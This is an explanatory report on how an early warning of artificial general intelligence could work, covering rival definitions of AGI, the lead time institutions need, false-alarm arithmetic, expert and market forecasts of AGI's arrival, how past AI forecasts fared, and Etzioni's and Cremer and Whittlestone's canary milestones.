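# Early Warning of Artificial General Intelligence and Preparation for Its Sudden Arrival

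## What an early warning of AGI would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most economically valuable intellectual work at or above human level. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technologies, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). For years people used it mainly in philosophical debate. They now also use it in company charters, expert surveys and policy papers, but often mean different things by it.

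An early warning of AGI would be a sign that appears long enough before AGI for people to prepare. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) explain why this would be useful. Policymakers find it hard to foresee a technology's effects before its release, and after its release they may be too late to shape them. Cremer and Whittlestone look for a time in between, when an application is close enough for people to influence it but its effects have not yet begun. On this view, a warning can also come too early for anyone to act on it, as an announcement in 1997 that AGI was possible would have.

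Lead time is the interval between a recognisable sign of AGI and its arrival. For the purposes of preparation, the arrival is sudden if the lead time is shorter than an institution needs to respond. The same arrival can therefore be sudden for a parliament but not for a software company.

### Which event the warning is about

Different definitions of AGI describe different events. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, compare nine, including the reference in OpenAI's charter to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, the charter's definition includes physical work. Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, examined one recruitment site's list of the ten most common jobs in the United States, which begins with cashiers, food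 preparation workers and stocking associates. They pointed out that most of the ten need more manual dexterity than robots had. A warning based on the literal definition would therefore not come until robots caught up. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. Restricting the definition to intellectual work removes the ambiguity, and AGI defined that way would arrive earlier.

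Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter target, high-level machine intelligence, which is the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A single task that machines can't do this way is enough to delay it. Forecasts can also vary with the wording of the question, even when the target hardly changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, asking about either every task or every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at the jobs made up of those tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models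 largely drafted and researchers checked, attributes the later date to a requirement of economic deployment. The survey's wording rules that out, because both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues have no settled explanation for the 69-year gap, but suspect that much of it comes from framing.

Morris and colleagues propose several "Levels of AGI" rather than a single threshold. They grade a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the higher levels as the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile, and better than every human. Morris and colleagues judge that many existing definitions of AGI fit the Competent level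 while OpenAI's fits the 99th-percentile level, so two warnings of "AGI" could refer to systems two levels apart.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI without reference to economics, as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains. The domains come from the psychology of intelligence testing and are weighted equally. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% in total and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with both at zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have superseded these two, but the equal weights still matter for any alarm because hearing counts for as much as reasoning. A system could therefore conduct all AI research without human help, which the paper lists separately as "Recursive AI", and still score below 100% for AGI because it was poor at perceiving rhythm.

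| Definition | Whom the machine has to match | Effect on an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable intellectual work | Human workers, at most paid intellectual work | Can sound while some tasks still defeat the machine |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers, at every task, on quality and cost | Sounds late, because the hardest task sets the date |
| "Competent AGI" | The median skilled adult, at most non-physical tasks | Sounds early, with higher rungs still to come |
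| Psychometric definition | A well-educated adult, in ten cognitive domains | Can sound before or after machines take over paid work |

When AGI counts as having arrived also depends on the comparison group. In a sequel to "Levels of AGI", Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten mental faculties against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting a percentile for each faculty instead of a total score. In writing or programming, the median of that sample is easier to match than the median of people who already have the skill.

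Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 and applied five families of definition and one sceptical position. The claim passed under the family that considers only task performance and failed under three others. It stayed open under the economic family, for lack of evidence that machines were replacing workers, and the sceptical position rules out yes-or-no verdicts on AGI. Because one researcher chose the definitions and did the scoring, the results illustrate the effect of definitions more than they measure it. Even so, an institution that promises to act "when AGI arrives" commits itself to little until it names a definition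 and someone to certify that a system meets it.

### Ability, deployment and social change

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI can mean three different dates by its arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when an ability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system; the date when products and workplaces use it widely; and the date when productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

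The time between the dates is uncertain. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues cite ChatGPT's growth as a reason not to count on the old delays, and add that a capable enough AI might help to spread itself. But user numbers are a sign of deployment, and the decades of delay with electricity came between deployment and productivity. ChatGPT's growth is therefore good evidence that the gap between ability and use has shrunk, but weak evidence about the gap between use and productivity.

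How early a warning must come depends on the harm. People worried that a developer will lose control of a system, or that thieves will steal it, need notice before the ability exists, because the danger begins inside the company. A ministry planning to retrain workers can watch the labour market and will usually have longer. Even a timely warning of AGI could come too late for some dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, or run a cyber campaign against critical infrastructure, among the kinds that may appear before AGI.

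Morris and colleagues date AGI from when a system has the ability, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Evidence that machines have replaced workers would be hard to dispute, but it would confirm the ability only after businesses had been using it for some time.

### The lead-time test

People who manage floods and storms have long experience building warning systems. United Nations guidance divides such a system into four parts: knowledge of the hazard, monitoring, communication of the warning, and capacity to respond. Monitoring a river does little for a town if its residents can't respond to a flood warning because there is no road out.

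Each part of a warning system is difficult to apply to AGI. Hydrologists understand the flood hazard from a long record of floods, but there is no record of earlier AGI arrivals, and people also disagree about how to define AGI. Monitoring has to keep pace with the technology. Sarma and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates before the end of the year because AI abilities had advanced too fast for its annual cycle. Communication means getting word from the people who see a sign, often employees of an AI company, to the people with authority to act. The capacity to respond has to exist beforehand, since an agency that starts hiring only after the warning will use up the lead time on recruitment.

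All four parts take time, and this gives a test for any proposed warning. It is useful only if

lead time > time to detect + time to verify + time to decide + time to carry out.

Suppose that the first clear sign appears 26 weeks before AGI, and that somebody takes four weeks to notice it and arrange a check. METR, an outside evaluator, spent eleven weeks on the work behind its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If this check took as long, eleven weeks would remain to decide and act. In that time, a company's executives can postpone a release, restrict which employees use the model, or move staff onto security.

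Six months' notice would be enough for the company but not for a legislature working at its usual pace. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on large AI developers, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, a little over a year later. Adding that year to the fifteen weeks for detection and checking gives about sixteen months, not counting the time needed to draft the law and vote on it.

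These durations can be shortened. Lawmakers choose when a law takes effect, and in an emergency they can choose the same day. They can also pass a law in advance whose powers apply only once a stated condition is met, so that most of the deciding is done before the warning arrives. An evaluator with standing access to a company's data would probably need less than eleven weeks. But Cremer and Whittlestone want warnings to give the public a say, through citizen juries and similar assemblies, and a decision that includes them takes longer than one made by a minister or a chief executive.

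Another difficulty is that nobody will know how much time is left when the sign appears. Planners can only ask which responses would fit into six months, which would fit into two years, and what they would regret not having started. Their answers depend heavily on their assumptions. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

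### Missed alarms and false alarms

A sign can pass the lead-time test and still be wrong. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. Suppose an alarm sounds in good time in 80% of the years when AGI is coming, and also sounds in 10% of the years when it is not. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can measure such rates for AGI without past arrivals to count.

Imagine 1,000 such years. AGI comes in 50 of them, and the alarm catches 40 and misses 10. In the other 950 years it sounds 95 times for nothing. The alarm has then sounded 135 times, and 40 of those were real:

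(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 30%.

An alarm that sounds in 80% of the years when AGI arrives is thus wrong 70% of the times it sounds. Years without AGI's arrival far outnumber years with it, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than true ones. The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of AGI that year from 5% to 30%, and silence lowers it to about 1%.

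Reducing false alarms would raise the 30% chance that an alarm is correct much more than improving detection would. Catching every true case would raise it only to about 34%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 68%. Requiring two alarms to agree would raise it to 77% if their errors were independent, but the pair would catch only 64% of true cases. Their errors would probably not be independent if both alarms relied on the same benchmarks. Waiting for more evidence is the usual way to avoid a false alarm, but it reduces the lead time, and a correct alarm that sounds too late for anyone to respond counts as a miss.

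The risk of a false alarm also accumulates. At a rate of 10% a year, the chance of at least one in a decade without AGI is about 65%. An institution that built this alarm should therefore expect to be embarrassed by it at some point, and should choose its first responses with that in mind. A 30% chance of AGI within the year may justify bringing forward a security review, but not closing an industry.

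### Evidence and a signal to act

Anything that raises the odds counts as an alarm under this arithmetic, whether it is smoke in a corridor or a benchmark score. People may learn less about a fire from a fire bell than from smoke, but everyone hears the bell, knows that the others hear it, and has learned beforehand that it means leaving the building. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 argument that AGI has no fire alarm depends on this difference.

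An AI company can try to provide early warning by setting a threshold in advance, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has done for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, about sixteen weeks later, and even with access to internal data METR could say only that a crossing was plausible. For the threshold to work as a warning, the company, its reviewers and governments would have to recognise a crossing from the same facts and have decided beforehand what each of them would do next.

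## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and how past forecasts did

A forecast is the earliest possible warning of AGI, because forecasters do not have to wait for signs that it is near. It may give people decades to prepare. But anyone who acts on a forecast has to trust its date, and published dates range from 2027 to the next century.

### How each method produces a date

The best-known survey date, 2047, comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. It is calculated from an average of the responses, so any given respondent, or even all of them, may not have given that date. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, asked half of the participants how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The group then fitted a smooth curve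 to each of 1,714 responses, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

Averaging can hide wide disagreement. If one researcher puts the chance by 2047 at 90% and another puts it at 10%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the chance is 50%. The actual survey answers also varied widely. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that pools the questions about tasks and occupations, the median expert gives automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave it 1% or less by 2048.

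Respondents to the 2022 survey gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at every task by 2060. In the next survey, a little over a year later, that date moved to 2047, and the date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The samples also differed, since AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues for the later survey, up from two, and had about four times as many participants.

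Forecasting platforms collect estimates from anyone who wants to take part, and update them continuously. Some, such as Metaculus, score forecasters with a rule that rewards them most, on average, for reporting the probability they believe. Others are markets where people bet. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has a good record on precise short-term questions, but its AGI forecasts, like all long-range forecasts, can't be scored until the question resolves. A market bet on 2050 also ties up money until 2050, so few people place one, and a rich trader can move the price. Platforms also need criteria that a referee can check, which are usually narrower than AGI and easier to meet, and this makes the forecast date earlier.

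Models based on computing power estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and when a developer could afford it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a guide to how much computation would be needed. If training AGI took 10³⁰ operations and the largest training run so far used 10²⁶, a developer would need 10,000 times as much effective computing power. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, because developers use about four times as much computation each year and better algorithms make each operation about 2.5 times as effective. At that rate, reaching the required level would take four years, or ten years if AGI required 10³⁶ operations. If developers stopped adding computing power and only the algorithms improved, the two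 cases would take about 10 and 25 years.

Forecasts based on the brain's computation assume that a machine with the same computing power would have the brain's abilities, and estimates of that computation differ by several powers of ten. Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues cite a later analysis that put newer trends into models of this kind and got about 2030.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its AGI forecasts on an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they originally estimated the computing power needed for this milestone from time horizons, the length of task that an AI can complete. They call this method serviceable but very weak,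 since nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, and assume that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate. For example, if uplift were 2 today and the part above 1 doubled every six months, uplift would be 3 after six months and 5 after a year. The forecast then depends on how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and on whether engineers can judge their own uplift.

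### What investors seem to expect

Investors also make forecasts implicitly through their spending, although they rarely state a date. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. By comparison, the largest single project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Investors who spend this much presumably expect a large return, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the biggest spenders are often the companies with the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts are not independent evidence. A company may also spend mainly because it fears that a rival will succeed.

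Interest rates offer a more general test. Korinek, citing work by Trevor Chow and co-authors from 2023, notes that they may rise along with expectations of growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and lenders can then charge more. A standard formula in economics expresses this as

r = ρ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If people came to expect growth of 10% a year from AGI, the rate would be 11%. Expecting a catastrophe has a similar effect, because there is little point in saving for a year one may not live to see. A 5% annual chance of extinction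 adds about five points to ρ.

On this argument, low real rates on 30-year bonds are evidence that investors do not expect AGI to transform the economy within 30 years. They are weaker evidence that it won't, since investors can be wrong, and an investor who sees the mistake may have to wait years for prices to correct. High rates are even harder to interpret because heavy government borrowing also raises them. The formula also depends on who gains from AGI. If workers expect it to cut their wages, they have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down.

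### Why current estimates differ by decades

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the newest large panel, which regularly questions AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting geopolitical questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's latest results on AGI, from April and May 2026. The AI Futures Project published its newest dates in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

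| Forecasters | When | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus users, in Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
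| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Some of the gaps come from how people asked the question, as with the two dates from Grace and colleagues, or from how they reported the answer. The institute's forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 only on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the experts gave the two answers separately, but quoting 2050 without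 the assumption still makes the forecast several years too early.

A forecaster's most likely year is also different from their median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario with a rapid takeoff in 2027, and many readers took that year as the group's forecast. In a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. For AGI, the median is usually later than the most likely year because AGI can arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier.

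The institute's question also asks when most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. Answers to questions of this kind are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented early results from the panel, treated the panelists' predictions of what the panel would say as ordinary probabilities. Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected the post and the underlying report.

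Differences in how the forecasts define AGI explain less of the remaining gap than one might expect. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Lifland and colleagues use a harder standard, comparison with top experts, yet give a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. The institute's experts give their easier target only about a 20% chance by 2039. Requiring a limited price, commercial release and general agreement pushes the institute's date back, but probably not by a decade or more.

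Most of the remaining difference between forecasts seems to reflect real disagreement about how AI will progress. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often forecast very different dates. Some expect larger versions of present systems to reach AGI, helped by AI that does AI research. Others, like the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, think that language models lack something essential, such as a model of the physical world or an ability to plan, and that people will have to invent it. Those who see AI as a normal technology may accept an early date for AGI-level capability and still expect the economy to change slowly.

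The institute's panelists also answered six months before METR published its assessment of progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues name that assessment as the biggest single reason for their new dates. Anthropic had forecast "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this forecast into a testable claim and rated it about 6% likely.

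### How past forecasts did

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes, so the oldest evidence comes from expired forecasts. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. Sarma and colleagues caution that this pattern rests on limited data.

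The Metaculus median has not followed this pattern, since it was 50 years ahead in 2020 and only seven years ahead in early 2026. But respondents to the 2023 survey put high-level machine intelligence 24 years ahead, and in 2026 the institute's experts also put AGI 24 years ahead. The panels and definitions differ, so this may be a coincidence. Still, it is worrying that both answers fall within the range Armstrong and Sotala found for predictions made without special insight.

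Forecasts of particular achievements are easier to score than forecasts of AGI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. An event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in twelve, so this result alone would prove little about the forecasters' accuracy.

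Other forecasts missed in the same way. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI test scores for June 2022. They predicted a best score of about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the actual score was about 50%. Their forecast was also too low for a broad test of knowledge, though too high for a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate tampering with images.

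Progress on harder mathematics surprised people even more. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that a further survey of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a later date, about 2054. Less than two years after that survey, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

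Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of his fellow forecasters were more cautious. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The institute's panel of experts and superforecasters expected the length of the longest task that AI completes 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured just over three hours while the survey was still open.

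Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On many tests, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, so a score that has hardly moved for years can climb quickly once it passes a few percent.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on their scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. Participants in a separate forecasting survey also predicted too high a score, 88% for the end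 of 2025 compared with the 81% achieved. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, which reached about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but overestimated the company's market value.

Famous predictions by individuals have done worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists five settled forecasts, of which one, an Olympiad gold medal, came true. The four failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, since most things they promised within six months took six to eighteen.

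This record supports Todd's claim that most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, at least in test scores, mathematics and revenue. It does not show that their AGI dates are too late by any particular amount. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and AGI needs many abilities that the tests don't measure.

### Dates that moved in both directions

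Forecasts of AGI have moved later as well as earlier. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, shifted his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described AGI as a decade away. Of the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, only Todd moved his date earlier during 2025.

The direction then changed again, and everyone in that collection who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly reversing his earlier change. He moved his dates slightly closer in August and by much more in November. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up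 as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's figures.

People who pay attention to evidence should be expected to revise their forecasts like this. A long run of revisions in one direction is more suspicious, since a forecaster who can predict that the next revision will be towards an earlier date should already have made it. Many of these people also read the same reports and talk to one another, so their revisions are not independent. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's assessment, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Ten people who revise their dates after reading one report provide much less evidence than ten who reach the same conclusion from separate sources. If METR's estimate were wrong, all of their dates would be wrong too.

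A longer forecast did better than this volatility might suggest. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Four years later, *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, said the account read like a slightly garbled but reasonable history. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Still, a forecast that gets the order of events roughly right is useful to planners even if its dates are off.

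### What a planner can take from a forecast

Sarma and colleagues rank the robustness of the signals that people use to judge when AGI will arrive. By robustness they mean how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

They rate three signals as high: growth in computing power, capital investment, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They rate the continuation of scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computation and data, as medium because that improvement could stop. They rate specific dates and forecasts of economic impact as low.

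The high rating for investment seems generous, given their own point that the spending and the bold forecasts come from the same companies. The shift towards earlier dates is better supported, since it appears in surveys, forecasting platforms and forecasting models. The reversal in late 2025 was small by comparison. Kokotajlo's date of 2030 was still far earlier than the medians of 2050 or later that were common five years before. However, the methods share some inputs, since survey respondents and Metaculus users see the same new AI models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

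Governments can therefore use forecasts to judge that AGI has become more likely within the period they plan for, and that preparation is more urgent than it was in 2020, but not to determine which year to prepare for. An agency that needs two years to respond would already be late if Lifland and colleagues are right, and would have about twenty years to spare if the institute's median is right. Waiting for these forecasters to agree could use up the two years. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as military planners treat a possible war, where they may plan for a scenario even if it isn't the most likely one.

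Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast chips were improving, then became a target for chip companies, which expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of early AGI can likewise help fulfil itself if it persuades investors to fund larger data centres and researchers to join AI companies. Forecasters who then treat the extra investment as independent evidence that AGI is near are partly measuring their own influence. A forecast of late AGI can reduce investment or make governments complacent about preparing.

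A warning can also prevent the event it describes. Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and in the same post they call for a pause in frontier development. If governments and companies followed that advice and no such system appeared in 2027, the forecast would look wrong, although it might have been correct about what would have happened without a pause. Stating the condition helps, but nobody could check what would have happened. Sarma and colleagues would like forecasters to also estimate how the date changes under different policies, since a minister who hears only that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by some year doesn't learn whether any decision would change that.

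## Milestones and indicators chosen in advance

A government that can't rely on forecast dates can watch for particular achievements instead. Some researchers propose naming these achievements in advance, so that people don't have to argue afterward about what a result means. They call such milestones canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air before it harmed people.

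### Etzioni's four canaries

In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a sceptic about the danger from AI, listed four canaries, or early warning signs, in *MIT Technology Review*: AI that formulates its own learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people do, AI doctors, and machines that pass limited versions of the Turing test by holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He left out the full Turing test, in which a person cannot tell a machine from a human, because he thought that passing it would mean human-level AI had already arrived.

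AI has clearly reached the conversation milestone that Etzioni called a canary. When he told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, Alexa could not work out what "it" meant. Chatbots now handle such sentences easily. Erika Johnson reports for the University of California that in a full Turing test in March 2025, participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. By Etzioni's standard, human-level AI was then already here, but few people drew that conclusion.

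Etzioni's self-driving milestone is being met gradually. Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists Waymo's crash-rate comparisons with human drivers among the established measures of AI outside text. But Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and Etzioni's milestone also requires human-level driving in unusual situations.

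An AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications, consult colleagues and cope with surprises. Chatbots answer many medical questions well, but no system does the whole job. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) cites a 2025 study in which models still answered medical test questions correctly when key information was missing, but became unreliable when the questions were changed slightly. This suggests that the models had partly learned the tests rather than the medicine.

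The evidence on learning problems is mixed. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to discover the goal as well as reach it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. However, the foundation chose the environments, whereas Etzioni had in mind something more like a teenager who wants independence, decides to learn to drive, and notices that parking needs more practice.

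Etzioni expected "ample time" to prepare after AI reached one of his warning milestones, such as doing a doctor's job. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a doctor's job requires so many abilities that human-level AI would be close by the time a machine could do it, while preparation might take many years. It compares Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund a disease-control agency until a local outbreak begins.

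The objection holds for AI doctors but is weaker for conversation, which machines had largely mastered by 2023, probably years before AGI. Etzioni's list therefore mixes signs with very different lead times, and it includes no threshold for how many must appear before anyone should act.

### Choosing canaries from a map

Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone propose a procedure for choosing canaries that a group of experts can follow once the organisers have picked the event they want warning of.

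The experts begin by listing milestones on the way to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise organisers to ask each expert only about what they know. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone, so that "current systems can't learn continuously" becomes "a system learns continuously".

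Next, the experts draw a map of how the milestones depend on one another. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The organisers can give arrows a stricter meaning, such as that B is impossible without A. The experts may draw separate maps and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.

The last step is to choose the canaries, the milestones that will serve as early warnings. A good candidate has many arrows leading out of it, or is a bottleneck, meaning that an important later milestone can't be reached without it.

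Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with two events, the manipulation of voters by online bots and the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. They define high-level machine intelligence less strictly than the surveys do, as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. In earlier interviews, 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields had named what kept machine learning from reaching that level. Cremer and Whittlestone turned the answers into more than 30 milestones, mapped them, and found three candidate canaries. The first is the ability to form abstract representations and attach symbols to them. The second is the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as other people's intentions. The third is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge so that it can be retrieved, updated and used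 in new situations.

On the map, flexible memory itself depends on compact representations, because a system can't store everything it perceives in full detail. Five other milestones then depend on flexible memory:

| Milestone | Why it needs flexible memory |
|---|---|
| Reinterpreting old data | The system has to retrieve what it stored and alter it |
| Learning from changing data | It has to correct stored data as new data come in |
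| Learning continuously | It has to add knowledge over time and still find what it learned earlier |
| Acting where rewards come late | It has to remember which past actions led to which rewards |
| Reasoning by analogy | It has to recall earlier observations to compare them with new ones |

An observer who saw a breakthrough in flexible memory would therefore expect progress on all five.

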